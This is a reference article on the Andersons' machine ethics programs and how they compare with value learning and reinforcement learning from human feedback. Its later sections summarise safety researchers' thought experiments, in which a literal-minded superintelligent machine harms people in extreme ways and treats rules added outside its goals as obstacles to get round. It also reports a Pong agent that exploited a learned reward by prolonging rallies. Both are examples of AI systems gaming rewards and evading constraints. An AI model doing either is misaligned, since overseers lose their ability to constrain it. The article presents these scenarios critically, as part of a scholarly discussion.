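# Susan Leigh Anderson's machine ethics and its relation to value learning and AI alignment

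## How the Andersons taught machines ethical principles

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher and professor emerita at the University of Connecticut, specialises in applied ethics. In the early 2000s, she and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, began to study whether a machine could work out which of two actions is ethically better and give its reasons. Most people in artificial intelligence then regarded this question as science fiction. The Andersons helped organise the first international symposium on machine ethics in 2005, according to the author note in *Robot Be Good*, their 2010 article for *Scientific American*. They also built programs that learned ethical principles from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

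The Andersons described this work as machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines' own behaviour ethically acceptable, as distinct from the ethics of how people use machines. AI alignment aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. In value learning, an AI system infers what is valuable from evidence about people, instead of a programmer specifying it. Preference learning fits a model to judgments of which of two options is better.

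In an interview with both Andersons for *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos heard Susan Anderson give two purposes for machine ethics. The main one was to ensure that autonomous systems treat human beings ethically. The other was to get clearer about ethics itself, which explains much of the programs' design.

### Duties without a ranking

Susan Anderson set out the aim of machine ethics in her 2005 paper *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*. She wrote that a designer who follows ethical principles can build limits into a machine, but then the human does all the ethical reasoning. The goal of machine ethics was a machine that does some of that reasoning itself. The designer would give it either ethical principles, or worked examples and a procedure for learning principles from them, and the machine would use the principles to guide its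 actions. She credited Michael Anderson with the test for success, which is whether the machine can judge a dilemma it has not been shown before.

The Andersons called this kind of machine an explicit ethical agent, a term they took from the philosopher James Moor. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons from them, while an implicit one behaves acceptably only because its designer made it so. Moor's essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, still called a sophisticated explicit ethical robot "futuristic". The Andersons wanted explicit principles mainly so that a machine's choices could be justified. According to *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), a user can trace a machine's choice to the clause of the principle that decided it, and trace that clause to the cases from which the machine learned it.

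The Andersons' team first tried hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program that applies this theory, named Jeremy after Jeremy Bentham. For each person affected by an action, Jeremy multiplies an estimate of pleasure (from +2 to -2) by its likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2), then adds up the results for that action. The theory is consistent, it always gives an answer, and a machine can follow it at least as well as a person can. But it would justify killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, and most ethicists reject a theory that does that.

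So the team turned to W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that no single rule captures ethics. Ross listed seven prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case: fidelity to promises, reparation for wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not causing harm) and self-improvement. Anderson and Anderson give an example in their 2009 article *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*. You have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today, but a friend whose car has broken down rings to ask for a lift and reminds you that you owe her a favour. Fidelity, beneficence and gratitude all apply, but they don't all support the same choice.

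Susan Anderson objects to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics because of the same commitment to duties that can give way. The laws forbid a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm, then require it to obey human orders, then require it to protect itself, and each law yields to those above it. She told Gounaris and Kosteletos that such a ranking makes the top duty absolute, whereas any duty can be outweighed by another in some situation.

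Susan Anderson's 2005 paper discussed Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order the robot Andrew to dismantle himself. The Second Law obliges him to obey, and the First Law stops him from defending himself in any way that might hurt them. Anderson adapted Kant's argument about cruelty to animals to claim that even if a robot like Andrew has no moral standing, people who get used to mistreating something so like themselves may go on to mistreat each other. In a note to the journal version, *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), she conceded that the Laws strictly speaking give humans no permissions or obligations, but she still thought it natural to read them as permitting people to mistreat robots.

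But the Andersons acknowledged a gap in Ross's theory. When duties conflict, Ross tells people to use their intuition, but machines have none, and people tend to give the most weight to whichever duty suits them. To fill this gap, the Andersons adapted John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which adjusts principles and judgments about cases until they agree. Their version starts from dilemmas in which duties conflict but ethicists agree on the answer. It uses machine learning to derive a general principle from those answers, then tests the principle on further cases and refines it where it fails.

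### MedEthEx

MedEthEx, the first system to work this way, only gave advice. Anderson started with an adviser partly for practical reasons, because it could cover one narrow kind of problem and the user could supply the facts and take over where ethicists had no agreed answer. Her stronger, philosophical reason was that a machine following ethical principles in its own conduct must determine whether it has moral status itself, while an adviser to humans need not.

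MedEthEx dealt with one dilemma, whether a health care worker should accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties came from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. The program scored each action on each duty from -2 (serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction). An action that allowed severe, preventable harm scored -2 on nonmaleficence. Because neither action forced treatment on the patient, autonomy took only three values: -1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that seemed less than fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that seemed fully autonomous.

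The harm at stake has three levels (none, moderate or severe), as does the benefit, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them.

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an otherwise deadly infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept. Accepting scores (-2, -2, +2) on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and trying again scores (+2, +2, -1), so the difference in favour of accepting is (-4, -4, +3).
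- A patient refuses a drug that would only relieve the symptoms of a virus, after hearing false rumours that the drug is unsafe. The worker should accept, because so little is at stake: (0, -2, +2).
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would add a few fairly painless months, having persuaded himself that he has no cancer. The worker should try again: (+2, +2, -2).
- A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a disfiguring growth from his face, and the doctor thinks depression explains the refusal. The worker should try again: (0, +4, -2).

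Swapping the two actions in each case gave four negative examples. The program then used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. In plain words, the rule it found was to try again when the refusal is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any preventable harm or forfeit a large benefit.

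The training cases rule out simply giving each duty a weight and adding up the scores. If the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are n, b and a, none of them negative, the antibiotic case requires 3a to be greater than 4n + 4b. The chemotherapy case requires n + b to be greater than a, so 4n + 4b must be greater than 4a, which is at least 3a. No weights satisfy both requirements, at least on this scoring. Separate clauses can fit both cases, because one clause can depend on autonomy alone while another depends on harm.

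The rule also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases. This is a real but small result, because eight of the 14 are fully autonomous refusals, which the worker should always accept, and the antibiotic case had more or less settled those already. The generalisation about harm is more interesting. The chemotherapy patient stood to suffer some harm and lose some benefit, and from this case the program derived a rule that the harm alone was enough to justify trying again. The virus case supported this, since the same modest loss of benefit had not been enough there.

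Anderson and Anderson believed that nobody had stated this rule before, though it was implicit in what ethicists already thought. They also thought it supported Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to help. It supports that view less than it seems to, because the asymmetry was already in the verdicts they gave the program. Those verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist, and the Andersons assumed that other bioethicists would agree. They used the same rule in a second program, EthEl, which decides when to remind an elderly patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to report to a supervisor.

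### GenEth

In MedEthEx the programmers had fixed the duties and the scoring scale in advance. By 2009 the Andersons wanted to fix neither in advance and to let the duties emerge from a dialogue between the program and an ethicist. GenEth, the "general ethical dilemma analyzer" that they presented in 2014, does this. It starts without a list of the duties that matter in a given domain. The ethicist enters a case, marks the better action and lists the ethically relevant features of each action, such as harm or respect for autonomy, with a whole number for how far each feature is present (positive) or absent (negative). GenEth then infers a duty to maximise any feature that is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and a duty to minimise any feature that is absent from the better action or present in the worse one.

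An action is then represented by a tuple, an ordered list of its scores on each duty. A positive case is the better action's scores minus the worse action's. Reversing the subtraction gives the matching negative case.

What GenEth learns is a principle of ethical preference, a rule for when one action is ethically preferable to another. It consists of clauses, and each clause sets a lower bound on the difference for each duty. Writing Δd for the difference between actions a1 and a2 on duty d, and v for a bound, the principle for m duties and n clauses has the form:

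p(a1, a2) is true if (Δd1 ≥ v1,1 and … and Δdm ≥ vm,1) or … or (Δd1 ≥ v1,n and … and Δdm ≥ vm,n)

One clause with all its bounds met is enough to make a1 preferable.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the method with assisted driving. The question is whether the car should take control when the driver is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. Their five duties are, in order, to maximise prevention of collision, staying in lane, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and prevention of imminent harm to persons. They supply six cases.

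| Case | Situation | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Better action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object ahead; the driver moves into a clear lane | (1, -1, -1, 0, 0) | (1, -1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, -1, 0, 0) | (1, -1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, -2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | The driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, -1, 1, -1) | (0, 0, 1, -1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, -2, 2) |
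| 4 | Hay bale ahead, a vehicle close behind, no other lane free; the driver starts to brake | (-1, 0, -1, 0, 2) | (-2, 0, 1, 0, -2) | Take | (1, 0, -2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | The driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | (0, 0, -1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, -2, 0) | Take | (0, 0, -2, 4, 0) |
| 6 | A person ahead, no other lane free; the driver has not begun to brake | (0, 0, -1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, -1) | Take | (0, 0, -2, 0, 2) |

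In Case 2, the driver is weaving, and the choice is between taking control and leaving the driver alone. Each difference is the score for taking control minus the score for leaving the driver alone. Both actions score 1 on preventing a collision, since there is nothing to hit, so the difference is 1 - 1 = 0. Taking control keeps the car in its lane (1) and leaving the driver alone does not (-1), so the difference is 1 - (-1) = 2. On autonomy the scores are -1 and 1, so the difference is -1 - 1 = -2. Speed and harm are not involved, so their differences are 0. The positive case is therefore (0, 2, -2, 0, 0) and the negative case is (0, -2, 2, 0, 0). Together they mean that a gain in lane-keeping outweighs an equal loss of autonomy, but a gain in autonomy does not outweigh an equal loss of lane-keeping.

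GenEth starts with the most permissive principle possible, in which every bound is at its minimum and every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises the bounds until the principle excludes every negative case. Suppose it has been given only Case 1, in which a driver steers round an object. At this point there are only three duties (collision, lane and autonomy). The difference for each duty can range from -2 to 2, so the bounds start at (-2, -2, -2). The positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, -2). Raising the autonomy bound to -1 excludes the negative case, so the program stops.

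After the weaving driver case is added, one clause is no longer enough. To exclude both negative cases, GenEth has to set the lane and autonomy bounds at -1, but this also excludes the weaving driver's positive case, where autonomy is -2. GenEth therefore starts a second clause at the minimum bounds and raises its lane bound to 1. This clause covers the weaving driver's positive case and excludes both negative cases. The principle is now (lane ≥ -1 and autonomy ≥ -1) or lane ≥ 1.

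The drive to the hospital adds two new duties, speed and harm, but the principle already gives the right answer and stays as it is. The hay bale needs a wider scale, because the harm at stake is greater than anything so far, and it pushes the principle to three clauses. From all six cases GenEth arrived at five, any one of which makes the first action preferable:

1. staying in lane ≥ 1 (this covers Case 2);
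2. prevention of collision ≥ 1 (Case 4);
3. prevention of imminent harm ≥ 1 (Cases 3 and 6);
4. keeping within the speed limit ≥ 1 and prevention of imminent harm ≥ -1 (Case 5);
5. staying in lane ≥ -1, respect for driver autonomy ≥ -1, keeping within the speed limit ≥ -1 and prevention of imminent harm ≥ -1 (Case 1).

(The 2014 paper's commentary swaps the clauses for Cases 1 and 5, but the arithmetic works only as matched here.) The fourth clause shows the method at its best. Under it, the car should stop a driver from speeding unless doing so would put someone in appreciably more danger. The system learned that exception from the contrast between the hospital run and the reckless driver, without anyone writing it in.

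Six cases still leave large gaps. Suppose a driver can avoid hitting someone only by swerving out of lane. The principle's first clause ranks staying in lane above swerving, and its third clause ranks them the other way, which amounts to a tie. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything a driving system would meet, and they propose adding more. If an ethicist gave a verdict on the swerving driver, GenEth would have to raise the bounds in the first clause.

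When two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction and presents it to the ethicist. If both verdicts are correct, either one case has a relevant feature that nobody has entered yet, or the scale is too coarse to show a difference of degree. This is the part of the system closest to reflective equilibrium, although mostly the principle and the list of features change to fit the verdicts. The ethicist questions a verdict only when another case with the same numbers has the opposite one.

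### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test to check whether GenEth's principles matched ethicists' judgments. It adapts Alan Turing's test by comparing the actions that a machine and an ethicist prefer in a dilemma, rather than a machine's and a person's conversation. A machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's, but the Andersons set no threshold. The questions covered medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving, with a separate learned principle for each. The paper's wording suggests 28 questions per domain, but five ethicists gave 140 answers altogether, so there must have been 28 questions in all.

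The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. They agreed with it unanimously on 17 of the 28 questions, and there was no question on which a majority disagreed with it.

Two features of the test's design make that figure look better than it should. First, one of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, and the lowest rate among the other four was 75%. Second, about 60% of the questions were training cases, including six of the eight on driving. GenEth necessarily reproduces the project's verdicts on those cases, so an outside ethicist who agrees with the system there is agreeing with the project's ethicist. That is some evidence of consensus, but no evidence that the learned principle extends to new cases. Only the remaining 40% or so of the questions test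 that, and the paper gives no separate agreement rate for them.

The most contested domain was treatment refusals, the same dilemma as in MedEthEx. The Andersons attributed this to the question being ethically sensitive and to people being less likely to hand it to a machine, which fits their view that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. But the result is awkward, since they had picked medicine in 2006 partly because they expected more agreement there than in other areas of applied ethics.

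## The case that her work anticipated value learning and preference learning

GenEth learned from judgments that one action is better than another. Developers now train language models on judgments of the same form, using a method that AI safety researchers described in 2017. By 2017, the Andersons had been working with such judgments for more than a decade, so there is a real case that they anticipated value learning and preference learning. The evidence that anyone took the idea from them is much weaker.

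### What the two traditions share

Both traditions turned to learning because nobody could write the full rule by hand. Ross had left his duties unranked, so the Andersons extracted a ranking from ethicists' verdicts. Anderson and Anderson wrote in 2014 that listing every ethical preference case by case would probably be "difficult or impossible". Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) called it "difficult if not impossible" to specify by hand what an AI system should value. Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with superintelligence, compared the problem to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write down what makes something look like a cat, but programmers can train a system on labelled examples. A program that learns ethics from cases labelled by ethicists works in much the same way.

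Some of the details are also similar. Soares listed it as an open problem how a system could identify features on which its training data provides little information, and then query its operators about them. GenEth did this in a small way. It prompted the ethicist for a missing feature when two verdicts clashed, and its help system suggested what type of case might refine the principle further. Anderson and Anderson also considered attaching a probability to each clause, perhaps based on how large a majority of ethicists agreed with the cases behind it. They didn't build this, but it is close to how preference learning handles disagreement.

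Unlike later alignment researchers, the Andersons wanted the learned rule to be one that people could read. They considered statistical methods such as support vector machines, which can capture complicated relationships, but rejected them because the resulting models have almost no explanatory power. They also expected to have few ethical examples that people agreed on, which suited a logical learner better. Alignment researchers accepted opaque models and collected far more judgments.

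### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A programmer normally writes the formula for the reward, but nobody knows how to write one for a task like scrambling an egg well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had the program learn the reward from people instead.

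Their method runs three processes at once. An agent acts in a game or simulation. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network called a reward model learns to score the preferred clips higher, and the agent trains to maximise those scores, which produces new clips to compare. The reward model turns scores into predictions about people's choices:

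P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(a) is the total reward that the model gives clip a. If two clips have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that the person prefers a. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. The lead itself, r(a) − r(b), is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the person picks a. Training adjusts r to minimise a loss, summed over every pair that people have compared:

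loss(r) = −Σ [μ(a) ln P(a preferred to b) + μ(b) ln P(b preferred to a)]

If the person chose a, μ(a) is 1 and μ(b) is 0. If the person called a tie, both are ½, and the method drops pairs that the person couldn't compare. When the model's score for a is 2 higher than its score for b, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose a and 2.13 if the person chose b, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

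With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal in most of the seven games, but in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. The team also used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a behavior for which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward.

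Developers now use this method and its variants mainly on language models. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model to favour the kind of answer the raters prefer. In some versions, another model compares the answers using written principles.

GenEth's principle has a simpler task than a reward model because it sorts actions that someone has already described in terms of duties. A reward model has to learn the relevant features itself, and a second system then searches for whatever scores highest. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. The Andersons never tested a learned principle by training an agent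 to search for the actions the principle ranked highest.

### GenEth's driving cases as a preference model

The six driving cases allow a direct comparison of the two methods, which is this reference's own calculation. Suppose the reward for an action is a weighted sum of its scores on GenEth's five duties, in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm. The log-odds of preferring one action to another are then the weighted sum of the differences between their scores. Weights of (1, 2, 1, 1, 2) give the ethicist's verdict in all six cases. For the weaving driver, for example, the log-odds are 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2, an 88% preference for taking control. The last column of the table shows a second set of weights.

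| Pair of actions | Difference | Log-odds with weights (1, 2, 1, 1, 2) | Log-odds with weights (1, 10, 1, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, steering round an object | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Case 2, weaving | (0, 2, -2, 0, 0) | 2 | 18 |
| Case 3, drive to hospital | (0, 0, 2, -2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Case 4, hay bale | (1, 0, -2, 0, 4) | 7 | 7 |
| Case 5, reckless speeding | (0, 0, -2, 4, 0) | 2 | 2 |
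| Case 6, person ahead | (0, 0, -2, 0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Unseen: stay in lane or swerve to avoid a person | (0, 1, 0, 0, -4) | -6 | 2 |

The unseen pair is a version of the swerving case, which GenEth's six-case principle leaves as a tie. Staying in lane scores 1 point better on lane-keeping but 4 points worse on harm. With the first set of weights, the log-odds in favor of staying in lane are −6, so the model assigns a probability of about 99.8% to swerving, the safer action, being preferred.

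The weighted model's apparent advantage depends on which weights it learns. The second set of weights also fits all six cases, but it gives staying in lane an 88% probability of being preferable. Its training loss is lower (0.40 against 0.53) because the heavier lane weight raises the probability of the ethicist's verdict on the weaving driver. None of the six cases sets lane-keeping against harm, so the verdicts can't settle which set is right. A penalty on large weights would favour the first set, and Christiano and colleagues used such a penalty in their own training, but the penalty, rather than the ethicist's judgment, would then determine the answer in the swerving case.

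So the tie fairly reflects what GenEth had learned. It doesn't help a car that is about to hit someone choose an action, but an ethicist can use it to decide which case to judge next. Christiano and colleagues chose cases in a similar way. They trained several reward models and asked people to judge the pairs on which those models disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

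A reward model puts every action on a single scale, so its rankings are always consistent, an advantage that more weights or cases can't remove. Anderson and Anderson describe a principle as sorting actions into ranked groups of equals, but their six-case principle doesn't always do this. For example, three actions might differ only in their scores for lane and harm: A (1, -2), B (1, 0) and C (0, 2). The principle ranks B above A but ties both with C.

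### Why linear weights failed in medicine

Simple weights can handle the driving cases but not MedEthEx's. Anderson and colleagues stated in 2006 that linear weights could not express the relationships between duties, and in 2014 the Andersons said they had proved this formally. The antibiotic and chemotherapy cases contradict each other if no weight is negative. The other two training cases rule out a negative weight for autonomy. If a is the weight for autonomy and b the weight for beneficence, the virus case requires a > b, and the facial growth case requires 2b > a. Both can hold only if a and b are positive, so no set of weights works.

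This result doesn't apply to a neural reward model, because the model doesn't have to multiply each score by a fixed weight. It can assign more value to a step up in autonomy at one point on the scale than at another, or make the value of one duty depend on the others. MedEthEx's dilemma requires very little of this flexibility. One reward function that works is twice the nonmaleficence score, plus the beneficence score, plus an autonomy bonus of 0 for a score of -1, 3 for +1 and 13 for +2. By this reference's own calculation, that function matches MedEthEx's learned rule in all 18 possible cases. In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal earns -4 - 2 + 13 = 7 and trying again earns 4 + 2 + 0 = 6.

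This suggests a narrower reading of the 2006 result than the Andersons gave it. The function still adds the duties together. The linear model fails because the scale for autonomy makes the step from a doubtful refusal to a fully autonomous one small, while the verdicts imply it is huge. If the programmers had scored autonomy as 0, 3 and 13, linear weights would have been enough. But they could not have known those numbers in advance, which is a good argument for learning them.

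Some work in machine ethics still uses weights. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit start from a philosophical account in which reasons of different strengths determine whether an action is required, forbidden or permissible, and combine it with argumentation theory and machine learning.

### Earlier and independent roots

The main ingredients of preference learning are older than machine ethics. Christiano and colleagues took their formula from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 published a method for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Their overall approach followed work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, part of a line of research on reinforcement learning from human ratings and rankings.

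Another root is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000, and Pieter Abbeel and Ng used it in 2004 to teach machines from demonstrations. Both papers came before the 2005 machine ethics symposium. The method assumes that the person is acting more or less optimally and looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. Usually many reward functions fit, so the algorithm needs another criterion to choose among them.

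In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with applying inverse reinforcement learning directly to human values. A robot that learns that people want coffee in the morning should not adopt the goal of having coffee itself. People also behave differently when teaching than when simply doing a task. They modelled the situation as a game in which the human and the robot share the human's reward function, which only the human knows.

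In one of their examples, a person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Someone who values staples at 0.51 each and paperclips at 0.49 would normally make two staples, but the robot would take this as a strong preference and make 90 more. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, which is worth about 4 more to her than 90 staples. Machines learn better from people who know that a machine is learning from them, and this was part of the Andersons' approach from the start, because their ethicists chose cases in order to teach.

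The early work on rewards also assumed that reward is a linear function of chosen features, a form that the Andersons had found too weak for medical ethics in 2006. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' practical algorithm makes this assumption, and according to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour's work did too. Christiano and colleagues moved to neural networks for a different reason, because their tasks were too complex for hand-coded features.

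Proposals for giving superintelligent AI human values have a separate history. *Value Learning*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, dates the early proposals to between about 2004 and 2010. It begins with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The entry credits Daniel Dewey with suggesting value learning in 2011. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) defined a value learner as an agent that learns and maximises an initially unknown utility function (a numerical measure of how good outcomes are). Its designers only have to specify what counts as evidence about that function.

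MedEthEx was at least five years old by then, and ethicists' verdicts are a plausible example of such evidence. But in *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) credits Dewey and a 2012 paper by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt with the suggestion that AI should learn its values, much as children do.

### Who cites the Andersons

Four early papers in this work don't cite the Andersons, which is some evidence against direct influence. Dewey's reference list has eight entries, including works by Yudkowsky, Stephen Omohundro and Marcus Hutter, but none by the Andersons. Soares's 2015 technical report doesn't cite them either, even though it discusses Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the method the Andersons had tried to automate. Nor do the papers by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and by Christiano and colleagues, which have much longer reference lists. A later research agenda, *Scalable agent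 alignment via reward modeling* (2018), does cite earlier alignment work by Dewey and Christiano.

The Andersons, in turn, neglected research on value learning. Their 2014 paper, GenEth, cites neither inverse reinforcement learning, which was then 14 years old, nor Dewey's paper, published three years earlier. Its review of related research covers other work in machine ethics, such as Marcello Guarini's neural network for classifying cases of killing and letting die.

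Independent invention is a better explanation than influence, because the alignment papers cite a source for each of their main ideas and contain nothing else that only the Andersons could have supplied. The lack of citations to the Andersons doesn't rule out influence, though, since researchers also learn of ideas through talks and conversation.

The link that does exist came later, from outside the AI safety laboratories. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) discuss GenEth as an example of value alignment, alongside Microsoft's chatbot Tay and a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They worry about the naturalistic fallacy, which is inferring what people ought to do purely from facts about what they do or think. Tay, which copied abuse from Twitter users, is an example of this fallacy. In their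 view, a system that relies only on inverse reinforcement learning can't arrive at genuine ethical principles either.

Kim and colleagues consider GenEth "one of the better attempts" to avoid the fallacy, because it learns from ethicists' considered judgments, but they still find it unsatisfactory. If those judgments are only evidence of the right principles, a designer must already know the principles to check the judgments, and could then use the principles directly. If ethicists instead perceive right and wrong by intuition, as Ross thought, it is unclear what a machine should do when they disagree. Kim and colleagues would rather derive principles from the logic of action and use observation to check whether the facts satisfy them. Their objection applies at least as strongly to a reward model trained on the preferences of non-experts.

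## Why early AI safety researchers rejected machine ethics

The first symposium on machine ethics, held in autumn 2005, turned down a paper on superintelligent machines that could have started a conversation between the Andersons and the researchers who worried about superintelligence. Six years later, a safety researcher called machine ethics "a wrong approach" in the subtitle of a paper.

### The 2005 symposium

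AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, hosted the symposium. The Andersons edited the papers with Chris Armen, their co-author on MedEthEx. The collection has 19 papers and a preface (AAAI, 2005). Susan Anderson critiqued Asimov's laws, and James Moor wrote about the nature and importance of the field. Other papers covered utilitarian robots, deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) and the legal status of machines.

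Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to look much further ahead. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), he pointed out that people are stuck with the motives evolution gave them but can choose a machine's motives. He described a mind as a set of reinforcement learning processes, each with its own reward, and proposed machines whose reward is the long-term well-being of all humans, as people express it in their satisfaction with life. Borrowing from Rawls, he wanted the machines to do most for the least happy. They would keep counting anyone who died as maximally unhappy, so they could never gain by letting a miserable person die. Such machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people, and would give great power to whoever controlled them, so Hibbard called for a public movement to regulate their design.

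Critics in online discussions had already told Hibbard that his machines would fill the world with smiling dolls. He answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise humans and their happiness better than people do. Safety researchers later made a similar objection to machine ethics, arguing that a machine pursues the goal its makers wrote, regardless of what they meant.

Hibbard says in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that the symposium rejected his paper, but the organisers invited him to present a poster and a short abstract. He blamed poor reviewing, and said that the symposium had also rejected a paper on practical dangers by a well-known writer on AI ethics. This is only Hibbard's account. Reviewers reject papers for many reasons, and the offer of a poster suggests that the organisers didn't consider the subject unsuitable.

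Hibbard complained that the accepted papers on implementation all relied on logic, apart from Marcello Guarini's, which used a neural network. He called reinforcement learning "the essence of intelligence" and expected a machine that learns from experience to build its own model of the world, which could override ethical rules written in logic. He also complained that nobody had seriously discussed how intelligent machines would affect society. Selmer Bringsjord raised the dangers that the computer scientist Bill Joy had described in 2000, but only to rebut them.

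None of the titles in the contents list mentions superintelligence or unemployment, which supports the second complaint as far as titles can. The first complaint is partly wrong. Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, designed a household robot that uses probabilities and rewards instead of logic. Bayesian networks estimate the probability that, say, the robot's owner is having a stroke. The robot scores outcomes from -1000 (death) to +1000 (ideal vital signs), with a fever of 104°F at perhaps -800, and a planning algorithm finds the course of action with the highest expected score. Reinforcement learning uses the same mathematical framework. But Cloos set the rewards by hand and left a full learning architecture to future research, so Hibbard was more accurate about learning than about logic.

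### The safety researchers' objections

In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (2011), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called it "misguided" to let machines make ethical decisions. He wanted a new science of safety engineering instead, and challenged researchers to build systems that can prove they are safe even while they repeatedly improve themselves.

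Yampolskiy expanded the argument a year later with Joshua Fox, an associate of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, they complained that most machine ethics papers only argue about which traditional school of ethics to program. They listed the Andersons' work under "deontological", beside Asimov. Ross belongs to that tradition, but the Andersons had rejected Asimov's laws.

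Yampolskiy and Fox's larger complaint was that machine ethics considered only machines of roughly human intelligence or below. They expected a human-level machine to become superhuman soon, because it could continue the engineering work that had produced it. An ethics for human-level machines would then apply only briefly. People also restrain each other through law, trade and the threat of punishment, none of which would work on a machine more powerful than the state.

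They also argued that a machine could predict people's answers to moral questions perfectly and still not care about morality, just as a con artist may know exactly what an honest person would do. A test of those answers therefore measures "prediction power, not motivation". This objection applies to the Ethical Turing Test that the Andersons published two years later, which measures only agreement with ethicists.

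In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppable genie that announces it will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever. If none is ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as told. It has "superpower", so it finds extreme ways to reach its goals, and "literalness", so it acts on precise rules without common sense.

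They expect a superintelligent machine to be like the genie, and they try several theories on it.

- Told to maximise pleasure, it might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating one blissful experience.
- Told to minimise suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone.
- Told to satisfy people's desires, it might rewire them to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground, since that is easier than building a world that suits them all.

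Rules don't help much either. If designers add a rule outside the machine's goals, the machine will treat it as an obstacle and find a way round it. If they write the rule into the goals, they have to define words like "harm" and "human" precisely enough for a machine that takes them literally.

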